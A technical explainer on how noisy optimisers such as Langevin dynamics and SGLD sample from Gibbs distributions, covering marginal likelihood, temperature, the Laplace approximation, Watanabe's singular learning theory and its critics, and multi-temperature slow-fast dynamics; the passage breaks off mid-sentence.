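# Stochastic optimisers as samplers from a Gibbs distribution, and why training may favour regions of high marginal likelihood

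## What do "stationary distribution", "temperature" and "marginal likelihood" mean?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters until its outputs agree with a set of examples. The optimiser, the procedure that makes these adjustments, is usually stochastic, meaning that it uses a random subset of the examples at each step, so two runs on the same data take different paths. Large networks have more parameters than the examples can determine, so many different settings fit equally well, and fit alone doesn't determine which of them training returns.

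A small training error alone does not show that a model will do well on fresh examples. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) begin *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* by observing that a rich enough model also reaches a very small training error when the labels are random, and then its error on fresh examples is bound to be large.

If a stochastic optimiser's randomness has a suitable form, the optimiser keeps moving through parameter space for as long as it runs. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each region follows a Gibbs distribution, a concept from statistical physics. This distribution gives more weight to regions of high marginal likelihood, a quantity from Bayesian statistics. Mathematicians have proved this for idealised optimisers, but the claim that it also describes the training of real networks is a hypothesis.

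### Loss, prior and marginal likelihood

Take the network as a probabilistic model. With parameters θ it assigns a probability to each training output yᵢ given its input xᵢ, and the product of these over the whole training set D is the likelihood, p(D | θ). The loss is the mean negative log-likelihood over the n examples:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The likelihood is therefore exp(−nL(θ)), and low loss and high likelihood are the same thing. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over parameters, fixed before any data arrive; for networks it is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameters in the light of the data:

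p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which many authors call the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it as the probability of generating the dataset from the model if its parameters come at random from the prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

So it measures how well the model fits on average, which can differ a good deal from how well it fits at its best. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads and four tails in some particular order. One model holds that the coin is fair. It has no parameters to average over, and every sequence of ten tosses has probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. A rival model holds that the chance of heads, q, is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning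 Algorithms*, gives the general formula for this uniform prior, and here it yields

∫₀¹ q⁶(1 − q)⁴ dq = 6! 4! / 11! = 1/2310

The rival model's best value, q = 0.6, gives the sequence a probability of about 1/837, higher than the fair coin's 1/1024. But the rival's marginal likelihood is less than half the fair coin's, because it averages over all values of q, and most of them fit these tosses badly. If the two models started with even odds, the fair coin is now about 2.3 times as probable as the rival. Eight heads and two tails would have favoured the rival, with a marginal likelihood of 1/495 against the fair coin's 1/1024.

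Lotfi and colleagues also write the marginal likelihood as a product of predictions, each made from the data that came before. After a heads and b tails, the model with unknown bias gives the next head a probability of (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). If the six heads come first, they contribute 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 6/7 = 1/7, the four tails contribute 1/8 × 2/9 × 3/10 × 4/11 = 1/330, and the product is again 1/2310. On this reading, the flexible model scores lower because it predicts poorly while it is still learning the bias.

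The same effect appears when both models can fit the data perfectly. Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100, on data that lie exactly on a line. Both models can represent that line, but the polynomial spreads its prior probability over many other curves, so its marginal likelihood is far lower. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, and it makes the marginal likelihood useful for choosing between models that fit equally well.

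The marginal likelihood depends strongly on the prior. In *Marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics*, Oaks, Cobb and colleagues (2018) consider 50 heads in 100 tosses under several priors. A prior centred on fairness and one tilted heavily towards tails lead to almost the same posterior, with mean probabilities of heads of 0.50 and 0.48, yet their marginal likelihoods differ by a factor of about seven. This sensitivity matters for neural networks, whose priors are often chosen for convenience.

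### From gradient descent to Langevin dynamics

The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent steps the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by estimating the gradient from a random minibatch of B examples:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

Here η is the learning rate and L_B is the mean loss on the minibatch. The minibatch gradient estimate is correct on average, but individual estimates have errors. If η stays constant, these errors keep the parameters moving randomly around a region instead of converging to a point, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* describes.

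A stationary distribution is a distribution over parameter space that a further step of the optimiser leaves unchanged. If a very large number of copies of the run, each with its own random draws, are spread over parameter space with this distribution, they will have the same distribution after every copy takes another step, even though each copy has moved.

For SGD this distribution is hard to find, since the noise depends on the data and on the current parameters. Langevin dynamics, which goes back to Paul Langevin's 1908 account of Brownian motion, has simpler noise. It takes the exact gradient of an energy U(θ) and adds Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction:

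θ ← θ − h ∇U(θ) + √(2hT) ξ

Here h is a small step size, ξ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, redrawn at each step, and T is the temperature. Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (1992) proposed training neural networks by a version of these dynamics with momentum. Without the random term, this procedure is ordinary backpropagation with momentum.

What is the stationary distribution? In the limit of small steps, two things move the density p(θ). The gradient term carries probability downhill with velocity −∇U. The noise spreads it from crowded places to sparse ones, at a rate T (half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time). The net flow of probability is

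J = −p ∇U − T ∇p

If the flow is zero everywhere, nothing changes and p is stationary. Setting J = 0 and dividing by p gives

∇ log p = −∇U / T, and hence p(θ) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T)

The stationary distribution, with density proportional to exp(−U/T), is called the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. Under it, the downhill drift and the outward spread cancel at every point. The argument requires U to rise steeply enough far from the origin for exp(−U/T) to have a finite integral, which a Gaussian prior usually ensures. It also assumes that the noise is equally large in every direction and at every point, so that a single number T can describe it.

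The link to Bayesian statistics is a choice of energy. Let

U(θ) = nL(θ) − log p(θ)

Then exp(−U) is the likelihood times the prior, so at T = 1 the Gibbs distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Some papers use the mean loss L as the energy instead of the sum nL. This divides every temperature by n, so with a flat prior the posterior is the Gibbs distribution at T = 1/n.

Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, note that a Gibbs distribution can represent any probability density if its energy is minus the logarithm of that density. Saying only that an optimiser samples from a Gibbs distribution therefore says almost nothing about which distribution that is. The substantial claim is that the energy is the training loss, with or without a term for the prior.

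### Finite steps and minibatches

A computer takes steps of finite size, which shift the resulting distribution slightly. For a single parameter with energy U = kθ²/2, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with variance T/k. The update rule multiplies θ by (1 − hk) and adds noise of variance 2hT. The variance that stays constant under this rule is (T/k)/(1 − hk/2), which is about 5% too large when hk = 0.1. Maurer and colleagues explain that, in general, the discrete algorithm converges to a slightly wrong distribution. They restate a bound by Vempala and Wibisono in which the lasting error shrinks in proportion to the step size but grows with the number of parameters.

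The exact gradient is also slow to compute, because it takes a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (SGLD), replaced it with a minibatch estimate and kept the added Gaussian noise. The added noise has variance 2hT, where h is the step size. The gradient term multiplies the minibatch error by h, so that error contributes variance proportional to h². With small enough steps, the minibatch noise hardly matters compared with the added noise, and SGLD behaves like Langevin dynamics. Welling and Teh let the steps shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and the parameters can still move any distance.

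Their first test had two parameters. They drew a hundred data points from an even mixture of two bell curves, centred at θ₁ and θ₁ + θ₂, with true values θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. Setting θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 swaps the two curves, so the likelihood is identical. With one-example minibatches and 10,000 passes through the data, SGLD reproduced the posterior accurately, including both peaks, whereas plain SGD with shrinking steps would have ended up at one of them.

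### Temperature

Temperature sets how much a difference in energy affects the density. If the energies of two settings differ by 1, then at T = 1 the density at the lower-energy setting is e ≈ 2.7 times that at the higher-energy one. At T = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and at T = 10 it is about 1.1.

As T falls to zero, the distribution concentrates on the settings with the lowest energy and the dynamics become ordinary gradient descent. As T grows, differences in energy matter less and the density flattens. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) interprets a temperature below 1 as counting every training example 1/T times. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) calls the sharper distributions at T below 1 cold posteriors and the softer ones at T above 1 warm posteriors.

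Papers differ in what they apply the temperature to. With the energy U above, temperature affects both the prior and the likelihood, so the variance of a Gaussian prior is multiplied by T. Maurer and colleagues apply the temperature only to the loss. At very high temperature, their distribution approaches the prior, while the one defined by U keeps getting flatter. The two are the same at the temperature that gives the Bayesian posterior.

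Sampling from a Gibbs distribution is easily confused with Gibbs sampling. Sampling from a Gibbs distribution means drawing θ with probability proportional to exp(−U/T), by any method. Gibbs sampling is a particular algorithm that redraws the coordinates of θ one at a time, each from its distribution given the others. It works for any distribution where these conditional distributions are easy to draw from. Langevin dynamics samples from a Gibbs distribution but isn't Gibbs sampling, because it updates all the coordinates at once.

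### How temperature and marginal likelihood meet

Dividing exp(−U) by its integral over all parameters turns it into a probability distribution. Physicists call this integral the partition function. When U = nL − log p(θ), it is the integral of the likelihood times the prior, which is the marginal likelihood. Integrating over only one region of parameter space gives the weight of that region.

Temperature also gives a way to compute the marginal likelihood. Raising the likelihood to a power β, with the prior unchanged, gives a distribution that moves from the prior at β = 0 (infinite temperature) to the posterior at β = 1. The derivative of log ∫ p(D | θ)^β p(θ) dθ with respect to β is the average log-likelihood under the distribution at that β, so integrating this average from β = 0 to β = 1 gives log p(D). Maurer and colleagues build their bounds on this identity, which is standard in statistical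 mechanics, and Oaks and colleagues describe how biologists use it to compare evolutionary trees. For the coin of unknown bias, the average log-likelihood of the ten tosses rises from −10 under the prior to −7.17 under the posterior. Its mean over β from 0 to 1 is −7.75, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, 1/2310.

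## Why does a noisy optimiser favour regions of high marginal likelihood?

At T = 1 the Gibbs distribution is the posterior, p(D | θ) p(θ) / Z, where Z is the marginal likelihood of the whole model. Take any region A of parameter space. Once the optimiser has settled into this distribution, the share of its time that it spends in A is

P(A) = Z(A)/Z, where Z(A) = ∫_A p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Z(A) is the regional weight of A, and it splits into two factors. Let π(A) be the prior mass of the region, the integral of p(θ) over A. The function p(θ)/π(A) integrates to one over A, so it can serve as the prior of a smaller model whose parameters all come from A. The marginal likelihood of that smaller model is

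p(D | A) = ∫_A p(D | θ) p(θ)/π(A) dθ = Z(A)/π(A)

Multiplying by π(A) gives the central identity:

Z(A) = π(A) × p(D | A)

So an optimiser that samples from the Gibbs distribution visits each region in proportion to the region's prior mass times its marginal likelihood. This follows from the definitions for any model, dataset and region, so experiments can only test whether a particular optimiser samples from the Gibbs distribution.

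For the coin of unknown bias, splitting the range of q at 1/2 gives two halves, each with prior mass 1/2. After six heads and four tails, the model restricted to the upper half has a marginal likelihood of about 1/1,592, and the model restricted to the lower half has one of about 1/4,209. A sample from the Gibbs distribution at T = 1 is therefore about 2.64 times as likely to have q above 1/2 as below it.

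Marginal likelihood alone determines which half is more probable here because the two halves have equal prior mass. The narrow interval from q = 0.59 to q = 0.61 has a marginal likelihood of about 1/837, well above that of either half, since every value in it fits the tosses almost as well as possible. But its prior mass is only 0.02, so the distribution gives it a probability of just 5.5%. Shrinking a region around the best-fitting parameters can raise its marginal likelihood as high as the data allow, so comparisons are meaningful only between regions defined on independent grounds, such as separate valleys of the loss or sets of parameters that make the same predictions.

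### What a different temperature does

At temperature T the weight of a region becomes

Z_T(A) = ∫_A exp(−U(θ)/T) dθ = ∫_A [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T) dθ

The power 1/T applies to each parameter setting inside the integral, so the result differs from the marginal likelihood raised to 1/T. For the coin at T = 1/2, the odds on the upper half rise from 2.64 to 4.22, whereas squaring the original odds would give 6.99. If the temperature applies to the loss alone, Z_T(A) is the prior mass times the marginal likelihood with every example counted 1/T times. To weight regions by a power of the marginal likelihood itself, an optimiser needs fast and slow parameters at different temperatures.

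Physicists prefer to work with the free energy, which turns weights into sums:

F(A) = −T log Z_T(A) = (mean energy in A) − T × (entropy in A)

The mean and the entropy are those of the Gibbs distribution within A. The entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much volume that distribution covers. The odds of A over B are exp((F(B) − F(A))/T). A region can therefore have a low free energy because its parameter settings fit well or because it contains many of them, and T determines how much volume counts relative to fit.

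### Minima with curvature in every direction

How much volume does a minimum have? Suppose U has a minimum at θ\* with value U\*, and that it curves upwards in all d directions. Choose axes along which the curvatures separate, and write k₁, …, k_d for them. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Close to the minimum,

U(θ) ≈ U\* + ½ Σ kᵢxᵢ²

where xᵢ is the distance from θ\* along axis i. The integral of exp(−U/T) is now a product of one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, and each of them equals √(2πT/kᵢ). Hence

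Z_T(A) ≈ exp(−U\*/T) × (2πT)^(d/2) / √(det H)

This is the Laplace approximation. It works if A contains nearly all of the Gaussian bump and the energy stays close to quadratic over the width of the bump, which is about √(T/kᵢ) along each axis.

At T = 1 the formula separates into the likelihood at the minimum, p(D | θ\*), and a volume term, p(θ\*) (2π)^(d/2) / √(det H). MacKay called the volume term the Occam factor. It is roughly the fraction of the prior that remains plausible after the data arrive. For the coin, the best likelihood is 1/837 and the curvature of the negative log-likelihood there is 41.7, so the Occam factor is √(2π/41.7) = 0.39. The product is 1/2,156, only 7% above the exact value of 1/2,310 even with ten tosses.

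Differences in volume multiply across directions. Take two minima with equal energy, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 4 in each of 100 directions. Along any single direction the flatter minimum is √4 = 2 times as wide, which is a modest advantage. Over all 100 directions the odds in its favour are 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. For the narrow minimum to draw level, its energy must be lower by an amount Δ with exp(Δ/T) = 2¹⁰⁰, that is

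Δ = 100 T log 2 ≈ 69T

The temperature changes how large an energy gap the ratio of the two volumes can offset, but not the ratio itself, because the factor (2πT)^(d/2) cancels. The energy is essentially the mean loss times the number of examples, n, so a gap of 69 at T = 1 amounts to a difference in mean loss of 0.0069 with 10,000 examples and 0.000069 with a million. With the number of parameters fixed, fit therefore matters more relative to volume as the amount of data grows.

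In large networks the number of parameters tends to grow with the data. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, keep the ratio α of examples to parameters fixed as both grow. Dividing the free energy of each minimum by the number of examples, they get

u + (h − s)/α

where u is the mean error, h is a penalty from the prior, and s = −½ × (the average of log kᵢ) is the entropy per parameter. Here 1/α takes the place of a temperature. A wide minimum with a worse fit can now keep its advantage however large the dataset becomes, because every new example comes with new parameters that add to the difference in volume.

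If the curvatures differ by a factor of 4 in every direction and there are ten parameters per example, the wide minimum is favoured unless its error is more than 6.9 per example higher. Guessing at random among ten classes gives an error of only 2.3 per example, so volume would outweigh anything the network could learn. Real minima can't differ that much in every direction, at least not if training works by this mechanism. Zhang and colleagues note that their formula assumes non-zero curvatures, an assumption that need not hold when a network has more parameters than training examples. The usual proof of the Laplace approximation also holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow.

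Critics of "flatness" often point out that curvature depends on the choice of units. If a parameter is measured in units half as large, its numerical value doubles and its curvature falls by a factor of 4. Zhang and colleagues answer that the determinant of the Hessian is invariant under such changes. Strictly speaking, the Occam factor as a whole is invariant, while flatness without a prior still depends on the units. In this example, the width of the region doubles but the prior density halves, so the region's weight stays the same.

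Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, tested the effect of dimension by simulation. They ran Langevin dynamics on artificial landscapes with two equally deep, flat-floored minima, one twice as wide as the other in each dimension. The wider floor therefore had 2 times the volume of the other in one dimension and 32 times in five. As the dimension rose from one to five, the runs concentrated increasingly on the wider minimum. In another landscape, they favoured a minimum with a flat direction over an equally deep one without. These runs confirm that Langevin dynamics behaves as the theory predicts. The researchers also conjecture that ordinary SGD behaves the same way, but this depends on treating minibatch noise as if it were Langevin noise.

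In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also moved the parameters of real trained networks in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss rose by 0.05. For handwritten digits, the average distance was 45.4 with true labels and 6.9 with random labels. For small colour photographs, it was 17.0 and 5.7. Random labels define a different training set, so these aren't alternative solutions on the same loss landscape. But if the roughly sevenfold difference in radius for digits holds even approximately in many directions, the low-loss regions differ enormously in volume.

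### Minima with flat directions

When a curvature k is zero, the factor √(2πT/k) is infinite and the Laplace approximation breaks down. Neural networks have such flat directions, as Levine (2026) illustrates in *Math for AI Safety* with two adjacent weight matrices. If the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Many different parameters then compute the same function, and the best parameters form a curve or a surface instead of a point. Statisticians call such models singular. According to Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, almost all models with hidden layers or hidden variables are singular.

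The smallest case is a network with one linear hidden unit. Its output is abx for an input x, and its task is to output zero. The mean squared error is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the minima form a cross. By contrast, a²+b² has a single minimum at the origin, with curvature in both directions. The weights over the square from −1 to 1 in each parameter are as follows.

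| n | integral of exp(−n a²b²) | integral of exp(−n(a²+b²)) | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.16 | 0.0314 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 0.198 | 0.000314 | 630 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0280 | 0.00000314 | 8,900 |

Both landscapes have two parameters and the same minimum loss. The weight around the single point is π/n, so it falls a hundredfold when n grows a hundredfold. The weight around the cross is very nearly √(π/n) × (log n + 1.96), which falls only about sixfold or sevenfold for the same increase in n, so the ratio between the two weights is not constant.

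The volume of nearly optimal parameters determines the rate. Let K(θ) be the expected loss minus its minimum. The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is many times 1/n, so the weight is roughly the prior volume of the set where K < 1/n. For the single point, the set where K < ε is a disc of area πε. For the cross, it is the set where |ab| < √ε, which has area 4√ε(1 + log(1/√ε)) within the square. At ε = 1/10,000 these areas are 0.000314 and 0.224, close to the integrals in the table.

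In general the prior volume V(ε) of the set where K < ε shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means more parameters are nearly optimal. With curvature in all d directions, the set of nearly optimal parameters is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. For the cross, λ = 1/2 because one of its two parameters is effectively free, and m = 2 because the set widens where the lines meet, which produces the logarithm.

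For less obvious shapes, λ and m can be found by changing variables from θ to new ones, u, in which K becomes a plain product u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) … . The change of variables stretches volume by a factor |u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ …|. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is how many of them equal that minimum. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities, from algebraic geometry, guarantees that such variables exist whenever K is analytic, meaning that K equals its own Taylor series near every point. The function a²b² is already a product with both k equal to 1 and both h equal to 0, so both numbers are 1/2. For a²+b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with a stretching factor |u|, so the number for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2 as it should be.

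The step from volume to weight is a single integral. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, then

∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε) ∝ ∫ exp(−nε) ε^(λ−1) dε ∝ n^(−λ)

and minus the logarithm of this is λ log n plus a constant. Lin, in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, sets out the version with the logarithmic factor, where the integral behaves as n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

### Watanabe's free energy formula

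This short derivation uses the expected loss, but a Gibbs distribution contains the loss on one particular training set, which fluctuates around the expected loss. Watanabe's main achievement was to show that the fluctuations do not spoil the result. At T = 1, the free energy of the whole model, which is minus the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, satisfies

F = nL(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + (a remainder that stays bounded in probability)

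where θ₀ is a parameter setting with the lowest expected loss and L is its loss on the training set.

For a regular model, one with a single best setting and curvature in every direction, λ log n equals (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. This is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. The penalty is ½ log n per parameter, or 4.6 at 10,000 examples. In singular models, λ replaces d/2, as Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. The ordinary BIC can then lead to choosing the wrong model, according to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026).

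The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded set, which rules out the usual Gaussian prior unless its tails are cut off. The expected loss must be analytic, which it need not be for a network of ReLU units, because they have a kink at zero. Watanabe also requires "relatively finite variance". Let f be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that θ₀ gives an example to the probability that θ gives it. The mean of f² must be at most a constant times the mean of f. This holds for regular models and for any model that can represent the true distribution exactly. It generally fails for singular models that can't, and the free energy then behaves differently. A large network trained on real text or photographs is plausibly a singular model that can't represent the true distribution exactly.

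The advantage of degenerate minima also depends on a prior that spreads its mass fairly evenly over parameters. If the prior density is positive at the best parameters, λ is at most d/2, and flat directions add weight. Watanabe notes that the opposite happens with Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information (the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood). That density is zero at singular points, and λ is then at least d/2. A Gaussian prior spreads its mass evenly enough, and so does the flat prior implicit in training without weight decay, though a flat prior over an unbounded space has no finite total mass.

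### Trading fit against volume

The formula holds for a small ball around one local minimum, with that minimum's own loss, λ and m, as Chen and Murfet (2025) describe in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. Among minima that fit equally well, those with the smallest λ take a growing share of the Gibbs distribution as n increases. When the fits differ, which minima have the largest share depends on n.

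Suppose region A has mean loss L and λ = 30, while region B has mean loss L + 0.001 and λ = 10. Leaving out the smaller terms,

F(A) − F(B) = 20 log n − 0.001n

At n = 10,000 this is 184 − 10 = 174, so the odds in favour of B, the region that fits worse, are more than 10⁷⁵. At n = 1,000,000 it is 276 − 1,000 = −724, and the odds favour A by an even wider margin. The two regions are equally probable at n ≈ 250,000. Around that point each extra example moves the log-odds by about 0.0009 towards A, so 5,000 more examples multiply the odds in favour of A by about 100. Watanabe describes a change in the dominant region as the sample grows as a phase transition.

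The remainder in the formula has little effect here. If it favoured one region by a constant of 10, the crossover would shift by about 11,000 examples. In general, though, the remainder may not be small at a particular n. The theorem guarantees only that it stays bounded as n grows for a fixed model, and the bound can depend on the number of parameters.

### Measuring λ in a trained network

Nobody can resolve the singularities of a large network by hand, but the volume law suggests a measurement. Sample from the Gibbs distribution near a trained network, with the energy nL and temperature T. The excess loss ε then has density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nε/T), whose mean is λT/n. So

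λ ≈ (n/T) × (mean loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

For a quadratic minimum, each direction contributes 1/2 to this estimate. Watanabe's 2012 paper sets the temperature to log n, about 9.2 for 10,000 examples, and shows that the average of nL at that temperature matches the free energy through the λ log n term, even for singular models. For neural networks, researchers draw the samples with SGLD and add a quadratic pull that keeps the sampler near the trained parameters. According to Chen and Murfet, researchers often use temperatures other than log n because the sampler behaves better at them.

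Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices and whose learning coefficients have exact formulas. It recovered the true values. For a small two-layer language model with 3,355,016 parameters, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) reports estimates that are a tiny fraction of the parameter count and nearly the same across ten training runs. If every direction had curvature, the estimate would be about 1.7 million, half the parameter count. The Laplace approximation, which assumes an isolated quadratic bowl, therefore describes that network poorly at the scale of the measurement. These estimates don't show whether exact singularities cause the low value.

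### Does one singular point govern the free energy at realistic n?

The identity P(A) = Z(A)/Z holds at every n. The dispute concerns Watanabe's approximation to Z(A), which assumes that n goes to infinity while the network stays the same. Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorem and admires singular learning theory (SLT), the body of work built on Watanabe's results, but argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that this limit has little relevance to real networks.

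Part of his argument is about the number of parameters. The coin's Laplace approximation had one parameter and was off by 7%, which hardly matters, but the same error in each of 1,000 independent directions would compound to a factor of more than 10²⁹. Errors in the asymptotic formula can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and in the worst case so does the number of examples needed to remove them.

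He also objects that exact singularities are fragile, since almost any small change to the loss removes them. In the cross example, adding 0.000001 × (a²+b²) to a²b² leaves the origin as the only minimum, with curvature in both directions, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1. But at n = 10,000 the added term changes nL by at most 0.02, so the weight of the square falls by less than 2% and stays about 600 times that of the ordinary quadratic minimum. The behaviour expected for λ = 1 appears only when n is far above 10¹². Predictions of the weights at a realistic n would therefore be misleading if they used the true learning coefficient. Those weights depend on a near-singularity, which the theorem doesn't cover.

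Vaintrob's main example is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a prime. A published analysis predicts this network's free energy using mean-field theory, a technique from physics for systems with many similar parts. Experiments with Langevin sampling agree. To leading order, each neuron's incoming weights are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the outputs are approximately right because the errors of many neurons average out. The free energy is then a sum of equal contributions from the neurons, and no basin around a singular point determines it. Its leading coefficient is a numerical integral whose value is irrational, so it can't be a learning coefficient, which is always rational.

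A later essay, *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, considers a case where the singularity is exact and the theory should do well. A network with 128 tanh hidden units and 256 parameters learns to output zero. When the 128 output weights are zero, the other 128 parameters can take any value, and λ is exactly 64. Vaintrob decomposes the output into a series of polynomials of rising degree. Their contributions to the loss shrink so fast that only the first few affect the likelihood at any realistic n. The effective λ is then far below 64, and would reach 64 only with more examples than anyone could collect. He estimates that the effective λ grows roughly as the square of log n. His sampling experiment fits that estimate, although he cautions that such sampling is delicate at low temperature.

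It is unclear how far this example generalises. In the discussion under *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a reader raised the case of a two-layer linear network, where λ does not grow with the width, and Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower there. With one hidden unit, that network is the cross, which the formula's leading terms describe well at n = 10,000.

In the tanh network, the singular formula underestimates the region's weight, which at realistic n is larger than λ = 64 implies. So the objection doesn't undermine the preference for large volumes. Vaintrob holds that the free energy of the low-loss region controls generalisation in Bayesian learning, and denies only that the geometry of a singular point explains the volume.

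Chen and Murfet reply by letting λ depend on the scale of measurement. They decompose the distribution of text into patterns, which they call modes, and prove under stated assumptions that estimates of λ hardly respond to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimate therefore describes the landscape of a simplified distribution that keeps only the stronger patterns, and the sampler's temperature sets the resolution. This would explain why the estimator gives stable values even for a network that isn't at an exact minimum of the expected loss. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) similarly suggests that, for SGD, a region is effectively singular where differences in loss are too small to stand out from the minibatch noise. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) instead drops the limit and extends the theory to finite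 n.

The reply deals well with fragility and clearly works for the perturbed cross, but it requires giving up the claim that the measured λ is the one in Watanabe's theorem. It is less convincing for modular addition, where the leading term comes from the spread of all the neurons at once and would remain even if one ignored the weak patterns in the data.

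## What happens when fast and slow parameters have different temperatures?

At T = 1, an ideal sampler weights each region by its prior mass times its marginal likelihood. Suppose instead that the parameters form two groups, one moving much faster than the other, and that the noise has a different temperature in each group. The slow parameters then settle into a distribution with density proportional to the marginal likelihood raised to the power r, where r is the temperature of the fast parameters divided by that of the slow ones.

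### Deriving the power

Write x for the fast parameters and let θ now stand for the slow ones only. They share an energy U(x, θ), and both follow Langevin dynamics, with x moving κ times as fast:

x ← x − κh ∇ₓU + √(2κh T_fast) ξ

θ ← θ − h ∇_θU + √(2h T_slow) ξ′

The factor κ multiplies the gradient and the noise variance alike, so it changes the speed of x but not its temperature.

Suppose κ is very large. While x explores all its likely values, θ hardly moves, so we can treat θ as fixed. Then x follows ordinary Langevin dynamics at a single temperature, and its stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution:

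p(x | θ) = exp(−U(x, θ)/T_fast) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−U(x, θ)/T_fast) dx

If T_fast = 1 and exp(−U) is the likelihood times the prior on x, then Z(θ) is the marginal likelihood of a model in which θ is fixed and x is free.

The force on θ is −∇_θU. It fluctuates as x moves, but θ responds so slowly that only the average matters. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives

∇ log Z(θ) = −(1/T_fast) ∫ ∇_θU(x, θ) p(x | θ) dx

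so the average force on θ is T_fast ∇ log Z(θ). In other words, θ moves downhill on the free energy F(θ) = −T_fast log Z(θ). Since its own noise has temperature T_slow, its stationary density is the Gibbs distribution for that energy and that temperature:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−F(θ)/T_slow) = Z(θ)^(T_fast/T_slow) = Z(θ)^r

This differs from cooling the whole system. Suppose that, for the coin of unknown bias, a slow variable selects the upper or lower half of the range of q, while q moves quickly within the selected half at T_fast = 1. Setting r = 2 then squares the odds between the two halves, whereas cooling everything to T = 1/2 did not.

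Stochastic averaging means replacing a fluctuating force with its average. Akyildiz, Ottobre and Souttar (2024) explain in *A Multiscale Perspective on Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* that this requires x to have, for every fixed θ, a single stationary distribution that it approaches from any starting point. Most averaging theorems bound the error only over a limited time, with a constant that grows as the run gets longer. A stationary distribution describes the long run, so the paper uses a newer theorem whose bound holds with the same constant at all times. It applies the theorem to strongly convex energies, which curve upwards at least at some fixed positive rate everywhere and so have a single minimum.

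The energy of a neural network has many valleys, and the fast parameters may settle within one valley long before they reach the others. Until then, the integral in Z(θ) covers only the valley they are in. The power law can still describe the distribution of θ for a while, but with a local Z(θ) that depends on where training started.

### Indifference, the joint distribution and maximum marginal likelihood

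When r = 1, the two temperatures are equal and the system samples from the joint distribution exp(−U(x, θ)/T). Integrating out x leaves Z(θ) to the first power. This doesn't require a separation of speeds, because κ doesn't affect the stationary distribution when there is only one temperature.

As T_slow falls, r grows and θ concentrates on the values with the highest Z(θ). In statistics this is maximum marginal likelihood estimation, or empirical Bayes when θ describes a prior to be learned from the data. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between averaging over x at the current θ and choosing the θ that maximises the averaged log-likelihood. Akyildiz and colleagues show that EM, several noisy variants of it, and some methods from molecular simulation discretise the same slow-fast system in different ways.

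If T_slow rises while T_fast stays the same, r approaches zero and the noise in θ overwhelms the force from x. The fast variables then still depend on the slow ones but no longer influence them, as *Dynamical Linked Cluster Expansions for Spin Glasses* explains for magnetic systems.

What θ does when it is indifferent to x depends on its prior. Adding −log p(θ) to the energy gives the density

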